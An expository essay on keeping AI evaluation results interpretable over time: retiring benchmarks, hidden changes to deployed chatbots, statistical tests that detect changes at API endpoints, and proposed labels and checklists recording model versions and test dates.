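A benchmark's makers can stop using it instead of revising it. San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to do so. One is saturation, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. They recommend repairing a benchmark where that is enough, for example by removing leaked questions, and retiring it fully where the task has become irrelevant. They propose that whoever makes the change publish a report that also explains how to interpret past results. Their partly fictional sample reports cover the programming benchmark SWE-bench and a smaller version of it, where some tasks have ambiguous instructions and unreliable tests.

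San Joaquin and colleagues build on earlier proposals. In 2022 Luccioni and colleagues suggested a central repository for retired data sets, and in 2025 Staufer and colleagues proposed stating in advance when people should stop relying on an evaluation. Stating the conditions in advance makes it harder for a company to keep a benchmark in use just because its models do well on it. It doesn't help with benchmarks whose makers no longer work on them, so San Joaquin and colleagues would also let outside bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, add benchmarks to a list of retired ones, and developers could appeal.

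They also want every benchmark to carry a version number, and propose assuming that any model tested before a new version came out was tested on the old one. That is sensible, but it requires a test date, which fewer than one in five papers in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit included. It also can't establish which version was used in later tests, because researchers may keep using the old one.

Testing firms already make these decisions themselves. When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, from its index in September, it called the test exceptional but saturated. The firm said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major model launches, and promised more changes "in the near future" without giving dates. Statistical offices, by contrast, try to announce their revision dates so users know when a figure may change.

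METR has kept its benchmark in use with a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A warning leaves the old scores comparable with one another, which replacing the tasks would not, but it does little to help anyone compare the newest models.

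## Can a date identify a system that changes without a new version name?

A test date narrows down which system answered the questions, but it identifies the system only if someone recorded what was running that day. A snapshot's name is part of that record. With a consumer chatbot, usually only the company knows what was running, and even the company can take weeks to notice a change.

### What can change behind a name

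A question typed into a chatbot passes through several pieces of software before an answer comes back. The company can change any of them without renaming the product.

The software first adds system instructions, hidden text about matters such as tone and length. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic began telling Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task required more detail. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

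A safety filter may then check the question, and a router selects the model and server that will answer it. Iacono notes that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, Anthropic could route it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A benchmark with questions about viruses or computer security could therefore partly measure the wrong model.

The weights behind an alias change when a company points it at a new build. Many chatbots can also search the web or a collection of documents, and *Version Drift*, an essay on AI evaluation, points out that rebuilding a search index can change the answers while the model stays the same.

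Companies can also store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), moving the language model A.X K2 from an 8-bit to a 4-bit format reduced its size from 646 to 370 gigabytes and its average over eleven benchmarks from 78.95 to 78.19. Its score fell by 2.5 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but rose by 1.2 on the programming test HumanEval, a gain of two of the test's 164 problems. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) found that many published differences of this kind are smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise. Precision may therefore matter little for an average score, though it can change individual answers.

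Several companies may offer the same open-weights model, and each host chooses its own precision, software and hardware.

| What can change | Does a dated snapshot fix it? | What can researchers do? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Name the snapshot |
| System instructions | No | Write their own, if they use the programming interface |
| Reasoning effort and other defaults | No | Set them, where the product allows it |
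| Safety filters | No | Record refusals |
| Routing | No | Record the model name returned with each answer, if there is one |
| Tools and search | No | Switch them off, or save what the search found |
| Numerical precision | Not necessarily | Run an open-weights model themselves |
| Hosting company | No | Name it |

A dated snapshot reliably fixes only the first row. A comparison of two versions of GPT-4 showed that this row can matter a great deal.

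### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They used the programming interface, kept the default system instructions, and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.1. The table gives most of their results for GPT-4, in percent.

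| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52 | 10 |
| The same code, after removing any text around it | 52 | 70 |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Giving an opinion in a survey | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Answering questions that need several Wikipedia pages | 1.2 | 37.8 |
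| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 | 82.4 |

(A number is happy if replacing it by the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10 and then to 1.)

Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. Developers build most of a model's capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which they don't repeat, and then adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning.

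The code results support them. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, so they failed a test that accepted only code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one. On the Wikipedia questions, formatting was a problem for the March version, which sometimes found the right answer but gave it in a form the testing software couldn't read.

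The prime-number result is harder to interpret because all 500 numbers in the first version of the paper were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They considered both versions equally bad at the task.

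Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. A model that always guesses "prime" would score only 50% on this revised test, but the March version may have been good at spotting easy composites and poor at spotting harder ones. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's result too, because they had left out composites with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues used have one. A model that checked only for such small factors, and otherwise answered "prime", would score about 97% on the revised test and 50% on a test with the harder composites.

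The June version still did worse on the revised test. Its average reply to these questions had shrunk from 638 characters to 4, because it skipped the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for. This was again a change in behaviour, and another prompt might have brought the reasoning back. But a published score measures what a model did with the prompt it was given, so a reader who sees only "GPT-4" can't tell whether to expect 84% or 51%.

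Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different dates, so their results show how much a researcher could miss by using a name that covers both, not that a single snapshot changes over time.

### Faults that companies reported

The system around a snapshot can change without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

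- From 5 August, the company sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- From 25 August to 2 September, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- From late August, a fault in choosing the next word sometimes removed the most probable one from consideration. It came to light after Anthropic rewrote code to fix an earlier problem, in which parts of the system calculated at different precisions and disagreed about which word was most probable.

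The models' names stayed the same throughout. If misrouted requests scored 10 points lower than others (an invented figure), the average score over all users would have fallen by less than 0.1 points in early August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. But two teams testing the same model on the same day could have got scores nearly 10 points apart, because a user sent to the wrong server was likely to stay there.

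The effects also depended on which service people used to reach the model. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. A test date is therefore more useful if the researchers also say which service they used.

Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside team with a few hundred questions would probably have missed them too. But a team that knew its test dates could have compared them afterwards with the company's account, or with Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), whose entries carry a date and time. These faults are a reason for some suspicion of Sonnet 4 scores from 31 August 2025, but not of scores from 1 August.

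The Claude Code episode of spring 2026 had a different cause. Besides adding the length instruction, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March, because long reasoning sometimes made the product seem frozen. Anthropic changed the default back on 7 April after complaints. A third change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear old reasoning once from conversations idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn until 10 April. None of this affected people who used the models through the programming interface.

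Complaints from users don't always lead to a clear fault. After similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no single large problem. The team did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, that long conversations lost accuracy each time the software summarised them, and that a bug that made the model switch languages had affected under 0.25% of sessions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that such complaints may also arise because people notice more of a model's limits the more they use it.

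### Testing for a change from outside

Researchers can look for a change without the company's help by asking the same questions at different times. A single different answer is weak evidence, because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the tests compare two samples of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. For samples P and Q, the distance is

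(average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q).

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples resemble each other about as much as answers from the same sample, and the distance is close to zero. To test whether a larger distance could be due to chance, one can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If only 5 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.005.

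In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints, an endpoint being one model as offered by one company. All 31 were supposed to run one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from the published weights, both at full precision and at the 16-bit precision that many hosts use. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One host's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results in advance.)

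Outputs can differ in wording without differing in quality. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, ran a similar test every few hours on endpoints from several companies that offered the same version of Kimi K2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, the test found no change in Moonshot's own endpoint but detected one in nearly every check of DeepInfra's. In December, it detected a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

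A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some companies return with each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the average probabilities of the possible next words. At GPT-4.1 prices, this would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint, against $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. It works only where companies return the probabilities, as they did for 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter.

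They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected open-weights models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. This is encouraging for snapshots, but the OpenAI data total only 6.9 years of observation and are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. No company confirmed any of the changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them said it made changes regularly.

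Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected changes without using the probabilities. They searched for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. A tiny change to the model then makes it give the same word every time. Over 23 days, this test found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The host Together AI recorded the cause of one of them in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected the name of an old Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

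All these tests need an earlier sample from the same endpoint or a reference copy of the model, so nobody can begin one after the change. *Forty Questions* (2026) instead identifies a model from its one-word answers. Most of the endpoints it lists matched their advertised model, but one sold as Kimi K2.5 looked more like its predecessor, Kimi K2. No test of this kind shows what changed, or whether a benchmark score would have changed with it.

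Continuous monitoring could still make test dates much more useful. Leshin and colleagues publish their results on a website that shows the history of changes at each endpoint. A reader who knows that a study tested Kimi K2 at a certain host in a certain week could check whether that endpoint was stable then, much as an economist looks up a date in ALFRED.

### What retirement does to reruns

Google's "latest" aliases, like OpenAI's `chat-latest`, move to a new release when one becomes available, according to *Version Drift*. A rerun under such a name may therefore test a different model. A snapshot avoids this but doesn't guarantee identical answers. OpenAI describes reproducible output as a best effort, and Anthropic warns that the same request can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero.

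A fixed name is also useful only while the company still serves the model. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months in 2023. Zhang and colleagues more recently found that sixteen months was typical on OpenRouter.

Some companies stop answering requests for a retired model, while others redirect them to another model. Redirects are worse for research because they can hide the change, whereas a team that gets an error message knows it can't repeat the old test. For example, a team that tried to repeat a test of the Mistral model at Together AI in February 2026 would have received normal-looking answers from a model twice the size.

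Economists are better off here because they can use records to revise their estimates for a past month. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of job growth in May 2025 using tax records that employers had filed. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is its saved answers, which researchers can mark again with a corrected answer key, as in the example of models A and B. But no record shows how a retired closed model would have answered a new question.

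Open-weights models don't have this problem as long as someone keeps a copy. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested one closed model and one open-weights model on finding errors in reorganised code. It documents the closed model unusually well, giving the dated snapshot (GPT-5.4-2026-03-05), the settings, the number of runs (five) and the month of the test (April 2026). The open-weights model, GPT-OSS-20B, ran on the researchers' own desktop computer. Once OpenAI retires the GPT-5.4 snapshot, other teams will be able to repeat only the GPT-OSS-20B half of the study.

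### A ten-week study of a chatbot

*You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting modified models, points out that a model can change while researchers are still collecting answers. This is likely in a long study. OpenAI updated `chat-latest` four times between June and November 2026, with no more than 62 days between updates, so any ten-week study of the model within that period would have tested at least two builds.

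Suppose a team gives an imaginary chatbot 500 exam questions between Monday 2 March and Friday 8 May 2026, ten on each working day. The chatbot's default reasoning effort falls from high to medium on 4 March and returns to high on 7 April, as Claude Code's did. It answers 70% of questions correctly at high effort and 65% at medium effort. (These two scores are invented.) The team asks 240 of its questions while the default is medium, so its overall score is

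(260 × 70% + 240 × 65%) / 500 = 67.6%.

The chatbot did not perform at that level on any day. The team could keep four records in place of a version number.

A test window gives the start and end dates of a study's testing. If the company publishes the dates when it changed the default, a reader can use the window to find out that the default changed twice during the study, but not how many questions the team asked before, between and after the changes. If the company doesn't publish those dates, the window only narrows down which versions the team may have tested.

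**Control questions.** The team could ask a small fixed set of questions at the start and end. *Version Drift* recommends a similar "anchor set". In this example, both checks would run at high effort, so the team would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Weekly checks would be better because five of them, on the Mondays from 9 March to 6 April, would fall in the medium-effort period.

However, a small set of control questions can detect only large changes. Chen and colleagues found that up to 7% of GPT-3.5's answers to survey questions changed when they asked the same version twice, while 27% differed between the March and June versions. With 40 control questions, a 7% rate would produce seven or more changed answers only about 2% of the time, so seven is a reasonable alarm level. A change that altered 27% of answers would set off the alarm 94% of the time, but one that altered 12%,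 as between the two GPT-4 versions on the medical exam, would do so only about 21% of the time. Nine weekly comparisons with the first check would also cause a false alarm in roughly one study in six, so the team would need a higher alarm level or more questions.

**Logged identifiers and settings.** The chatbot would show the same model name on all 50 days, so a log of names would not help here, though it would if the company had replaced the model and changed the displayed name. If the product showed the effort setting, a log of that setting would identify the 240 questions exactly. Many consumer products don't show which model a router chose, and even a careful researcher can forget to record what is visible. Iacono acknowledges that he kept no record of the routing when he used ChatGPT to help with his audit.

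**Saving each answer with its time** would let the team separate the two groups of questions once the company published its account, and report 70% and 65% instead of 67.6%. The answers might also reveal an unannounced change, for example if they suddenly became much shorter, as GPT-4's did. Other people could use them to check the work. Narayanan and Kapoor based part of their criticism on answers that Chen and colleagues had released, and thanked them for making the experiments easy to reproduce.

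| Record | Would it reveal the change? | Could the team correct the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Test window only | Yes, if the company publishes the dates | Only roughly |
| Controls at start and end | No | No |
| Weekly controls | Perhaps, if many answers change | Only roughly |
| Model name for each answer | No | No |
| Effort setting for each answer | Yes, if the product shows it | Yes |
| Saved answers with times | Yes, if the company publishes the dates, and perhaps without them | Yes, once the dates are known |

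Saved answers with times are the most useful of these records, and they are easy to keep. For an exam like this one, though, the team could avoid most of the problem by asking all 500 questions within a day or two. Researchers working with patients or students often can't do that, but they can at least put the questions in random order, so that a change halfway through doesn't make one subject look harder just because its questions came later.

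## What should a vintage label contain, and is it worth requiring?

A useful label usually gives the exact model, its release date, the test date, the main settings and the edition of the answer key. Several groups have written checklists that cover some of these items, but they disagree about which dates authors must report.

### What existing checklists require

VERSIO-AI v1.2, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, has 13 items in four groups:

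| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Which model | 1. Exact identifier; 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of access or testing |
| Why this model | 4. Its tier within the model family, and the reason for choosing it; 5. Capability frame; 6. What the authors compared it with, including the version |
| Configuration | 7. Reasoning on or off; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and search; 10. Surrounding software; 11. Prompting strategy |
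| Results | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

In item 5, the capability frame, authors state what their model represents, such as the frontier or the systems people ordinarily use. A study of the small model GPT-5.4 mini would fail this item if its authors presented the results as evidence about the frontier, but it could pass if they presented them as evidence about systems in ordinary use.

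Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject without review any paper that omits essential items, but their two documents give different lists of those items. Their paper lists the exact version, the capability frame and, where it applies, the reasoning mode. The separate specification, along with a template for journals' submission websites, lists the version and the test date. A study that reports everything except its test date would therefore pass under the paper's list but fail under the specification's. They acknowledge the conflict and have not yet resolved it.

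The specification's rule looks easier to apply. An editor can check for a date in seconds, whereas judging a capability frame takes some knowledge of available models. Missing test dates also did the most damage to Gringras and Salahshoor's own audit, because they had to assume the date for most papers. But the rule lets authors omit the reasoning mode, which can matter as much as the choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor expect public comments to lead to revisions of item 5.

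Iacono's six practices cover the whole life of a study. Authors would:

1. State what kind of claim they are making, and so how current its evidence needs to be.
2. Publish "Model Facts", a list that includes the exact model, the test dates and the settings.
3. Add a note on newer models when a journal accepts the paper.
4. Choose in advance a small set of cases to rerun, if the main claim is important and likely to change.
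5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a separate, dated version.
6. Name a date or event that will trigger a review, and describe results in sentences that carry a date.

Authors would summarise most of this in a one-paragraph "model-currency statement". Iacono wrote one for his own paper, which he produced with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. In the statement, he lists two Google models released after he finished collecting data, explains why they don't affect his findings, and promises a review by 17 July 2027.

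Medical researchers have several checklists. The best known may be TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) is newer. For software engineering, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*.

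The table compares what the five proposals require authors to report about the model and the date of the test.

| Proposal | Exact version | Release date | Training cutoff | Test date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model Facts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes | No | Yes | For closed models |
| REFINE | Yes | Yes | Yes | If there is no official release date |
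| Baltes and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All five require the version, but none also requires both the release date and the test date in every study. Only REFINE includes the release date, and it treats the date of access as a substitute. That doesn't work well for a product such as ChatGPT, because its well-known release date doesn't identify the build that answered the questions.

A sixth, short checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, covers the essentials for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. Ko and colleagues used it to check 159 medical studies for a version and a test date. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) have since updated it in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*.

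The edition of the answer key gets less attention. REFINE has an item for the version of the data set, which should normally cover a corrected key. TRIPOD-LLM has an item for the dates of the oldest and newest text in the test data, which would not reveal a correction. Neither Model Facts nor the titles of the 13 VERSIO-AI items mention the key's edition. Yet a new key can account for half of an apparent gain, as it did for models A and B.

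TRIPOD-LLM also has vintages. A panel meets every three months to consider changes to the guideline, and Gallifant and colleagues ask authors to cite the version they followed.

### One label in three lengths

The imaginary medical exam study from the start can serve as an example. The score, settings and snapshot name below are invented.

In the abstract, the label fits into the sentence that reports the result:

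> GPT-6 Astra (released September 2026, tested October 2026) answered 68% of the questions correctly.

The label adds six words. Months are precise enough here because readers of the abstract mainly need to know which generation of models the study covers. The label is next to the score, so someone who quotes the sentence will probably include both.

The methods section has room for exact dates and settings:

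> We gave the exam to GPT-6 Astra (snapshot gpt-6-astra-2026-09-03, released 3 September 2026) through OpenAI's API on 12–16 October 2026. We used high reasoning effort, no tools and one attempt per question. We scored the answers with the answer key of 1 June 2026. We did not test the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November 2026.

These two sentences take up about 360 characters. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the three essential items in their paper would need about 500.

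The third version is for software that collects results from many studies:

```json
{
  "model": "GPT-6 Astra",
  "identifier": "gpt-6-astra-2026-09-03",
  "identifier_type": "snapshot",
  "provider": "OpenAI",
  "access": "programming interface",
  "release_date": "2026-09-03",
  "training_cutoff": "2026-04-30",
  "test_start": "2026-10-12",
  "test_end": "2026-10-16",
  "reasoning_effort": "high",
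  "tools": "none",
  "attempts_per_question": 1,
  "benchmark": "Imaginary Medical Exam",
  "scoring_version": "2026-06-01",
  "score_percent": 68,
  "published": "2027-03-01",
  "replaces_record": "none"
}
```

With records like this one, a reviewer could sort hundreds of studies by release date or calculate each model's age at publication. If the exam's maintainers later corrected the answer key and rescored the saved answers, they would add a second record with a new scoring version and name the first one under `replaces_record`. Both scores would remain available, as old figures do in ALFRED.

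A record should also distinguish information the provider hid ("not shown") from information the researchers could have written down but didn't ("not recorded"). If the team had used the ChatGPT website and could not see which model answered, the label in the abstract might read "ChatGPT (free version, model not shown, tested October 2026)".

The label has no field for the capability frame, because what a study's results imply about AI in general is open to dispute in a way that a release date isn't. A correctly labelled abstract could therefore still end with "AI cannot diagnose patients", and the label would only make it easier to notice that the evidence came from one model.

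### Isn't the exact identifier enough?

Stating a model's release date is useful even when a paper gives the exact identifier. Specialists mostly don't need the date, since anyone can look it up from the identifier, but many readers of a medical abstract won't, and the identifier itself can mislead them. Baltes and colleagues give a model description in which researchers ran "version 0125-Preview" of GPT-4 on 10 January 2025. A reader could easily take 0125 for January 2025, but it stands for 25 January 2024, so the model was almost a year old.

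Even specialists can disagree about a release date. In one analysis, Gringras and Salahshoor included only papers whose model had a more capable relative released within 90 days of it. Most of these papers had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the relative was GPT-4. The two models' snapshot dates were 90 days apart, but with OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 they were 91 days apart. Using OpenAI's date removed that pair and lowered the median gap from 12.63 to 8.54 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few analyses are this sensitive to a single day, but it would help if authors copied the release date from the provider's announcement.

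### Can a date mislead?

The same two models show that a newer date doesn't mean a better model. The GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot of June 2023 came out three months after GPT-4 and was 12.63 points less capable. A reader who looked only at the dates would have chosen the wrong study as evidence about the frontier.

This is a good reason never to print the date without the model's full name, including words such as "mini" or "Turbo". VERSIO-AI goes further by including an item on why the authors chose that tier. Authors could also write "a small, cheap model" in the abstract, which would help readers who don't know the names.

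A model's release date stays the same, and anyone can check it. A capability score would be a more direct guide, but the score Epoch assigns to a model can change when Epoch adds benchmarks, and a general index may be a poor guide to performance in medicine or law.

### Will readers dismiss sound work?

Some readers will probably think less of a paper that gives its model's release date. If one abstract says "released May 2024" and another gives no date, the first may look outdated even if both studies used the same model. Baltes and colleagues mention evidence that people can lose trust in authors who disclose that they used AI. That is a different kind of disclosure, but it suggests that honesty can count against authors.

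The problem is worse when labels are voluntary, because authors who tested old models have a reason to omit the label. If every study carried one, readers would at least be comparing labeled studies with each other. They would also see how many published studies are about models that have successors, and might be less inclined to treat this as a fault.

A label should also state facts about the model, such as "released May 2024", rather than judge the finding by calling it "outdated" or giving it an expiry date. Iacono's statement deals with this by having authors say what kind of claim they are making. Gallifant and colleagues warn that TRIPOD-LLM is not a tool for rating a study's quality. Editors would be misusing vintage labels if they used them to reject papers merely because the models were old.

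### Are the scores worth labelling at all?

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Ehud Reiter, who writes about the evaluation of language software, doubts that most comparisons of models are worth much. He argues that nobody has reason to care which of two obsolete models scored higher. He has the same objection to comparisons of prompts, since a prompt that worked slightly better with GPT-4o may not work better with GPT-5.4. On this view, a vintage label adds little to such comparisons because few people need the results.

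He is probably right about many of these tables. But the results he does value need dates too. He thinks the highest score across a set of models is useful because it shows how close a problem is to being solved, but it shows this only for the time when the researchers ran the test. He also values failures that all the models in a study share, and a reader who wants to know whether such a failure persists has to know which generation of models showed it. Reiter himself describes the chatbots in his medical example as models "at the time the study was done".

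Labels could even help with his complaint. A table listing every model's release date makes it obvious when all of them are two years old, and authors might then use the space for something else.

### What can authors do about closed products?

Authors can't report what a company doesn't tell them about its chatbot. A strict rule would punish them for the company's secrecy and might discourage studies of the products most people use.

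None of the proposals is that strict. Item 1 of VERSIO-AI covers the exact identifier "the provider exposes", and Baltes and colleagues want authors to report what is available and admit the limits. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* is more specific, recommending that authors give the company's own version name, the exact range of dates and any changes the company announced during the study. It also recommends keeping transcripts where possible and disclosing if the company doesn't guarantee that the version stays the same.

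The test date is the one item that no company can withhold, but researchers have to write it down, which is easy to neglect. According to Iacono's statement, ChatGPT did not show him the exact build, but he also kept no record of his session times, even though he was writing a paper about such records.

Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting the "system fingerprint", a short code that OpenAI returned with an answer to indicate which set-up produced it. If the code changes, researchers know that something in the set-up has changed, but they can't use the code to restore the old set-up.

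### Who could require labels?

Journals are the obvious place to require a vintage label, because authors already follow their instructions. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest adding the essential items to submission forms, and Gallifant and colleagues want editors to enforce TRIPOD-LLM during peer review. A team that has kept notes can write the label in a few minutes.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose rejection without review as the penalty, while Baltes and colleagues say that missing details usually call for a minor revision and rarely justify rejection. The milder rule seems sensible for a missing date. Four out of five papers in the VERSIO-AI audit would have failed a strict rule, and many of their authors could presumably have supplied the date by email.

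A new checklist also competes with existing ones. The paper introducing *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 24-item checklist for studies of medical text summarisation, compares it with six others. A journal could avoid adding another by putting two date fields into the form it already uses. For this reason, Gringras and Salahshoor would like VERSIO-AI to become a small addition to older checklists, with the full version used for studies that none of them covers.

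Journals have no say over preprints or company announcements, so leaderboards might be a better place to start requiring vintage labels. The people who run them often do the testing themselves, so they know the model snapshot, the settings and the test date, and their software could save these automatically. The extra work would be keeping old scores online and marking which edition each one belongs to.

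Baack, Buschek and Bohacek argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) that AI developers' press releases and blogs now largely define the state of the art. They collected 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

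A company's announcement makes the model and its release date clear, so the missing information is usually about the test. Some of the announcements cited LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that changes over time, without naming the edition. Baack and colleagues had to infer the edition from footnotes and the model's release date. Companies could fix this by adding a few words to each score. They could also make labeling easier for everyone else by showing a dated build name next to each chatbot answer.

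It is less clear who could make developers do it. Those that sign the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to keeping their model documentation up to date. That documentation is meant for the companies that build products on a model, among others, and the commitment does not cover a bar chart in a blog post. Public pressure has not been very effective either. Gringras and Salahshoor report that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, has fallen from 58 to 40.

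Funders have an advantage over journals because they deal with researchers before the test takes place. By the time a paper reaches an editor, it is too late to start keeping a log. Gallifant and colleagues want funders to require a reporting plan in each application, which would make researchers think about dates and versions before testing begins.

Gringras and Salahshoor also want funders to pay for access to the strongest models. They worry that academics without such money will keep testing old models on free accounts while a few rich laboratories with ties to industry study frontier models. Paying for access could cost much more than a label, but the proposals are independent, so a funder could require the label and leave the choice of model to the researchers. Neither proposal would affect research done without a grant, and the audit can't show how much of the literature that is.

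| Who | What they could do | Main cost | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Add date fields to submission forms | Checking, and delays for authors who kept no notes | Preprints, leaderboards and company posts |
| Leaderboards | Save and show a full record for each score | Storing old scores and editions | Studies that others run |
| Developers | Label every score they announce, and show build names | Little money, but less freedom in presenting results | Tests by others, unless the product shows the build |
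| Funders | Require a recording plan before the study starts | Checking that grant holders follow it | Research without grants |

Leaving out labels also creates work, but for other people. Of the 761 records Gabashvili took from one earlier review, 210 listed ChatGPT without specifying a version. She looked for the missing details in the articles and supplements she could get. Checking the whole data set for this and other problems took 15 or 16 rounds. An author could have supplied the model's name in a few seconds, and the next reviewer may have to repeat the search.

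### Do checklists change what researchers report?

There is little direct evidence that the checklists for language models work. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues checked 246 radiology studies against MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM and found the reporting insufficient. All of these studies had come out by 31 December 2024, before TRIPOD-LLM appeared in a journal on 8 January 2025. The review could therefore serve as a baseline for measuring improvement, but it can't show that TRIPOD-LLM failed.

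Trends over time are only slightly more informative. In the VERSIO-AI audit, the share of papers reporting a test date did not detectably increase, but the share disclosing every relevant setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Neither trend isolates the effect of a checklist, because most of the papers came too early to be influenced by the newer checklists and the audit did not record what each journal required.

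Nobody seems to have compared studies from before and after a journal began enforcing one of these checklists, or run an experiment. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. They point out that the repeat audit will show whether reporting has changed but not whether checklists caused the change.

An experiment could be small. Suppose a journal randomly chose 100 of 200 submissions and asked their authors for a test date. If 18.4% of the other papers gave one, as in the audit, and the request raised the share to 40%, the journal would detect the difference more than nine times out of ten.

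Such an experiment would measure only what authors write, but it matters more whether a label changes what readers believe. To test that, researchers could show one group of doctors an abstract that says "GPT-6 Astra (released September 2026, tested October 2026)" and another group the same abstract without the dates. A year after the test, they could ask both groups how well they expect a current system to do on the exam. If the answers were the same, the label would still help people who compare many studies, but it would do little for a doctor who reads only one.
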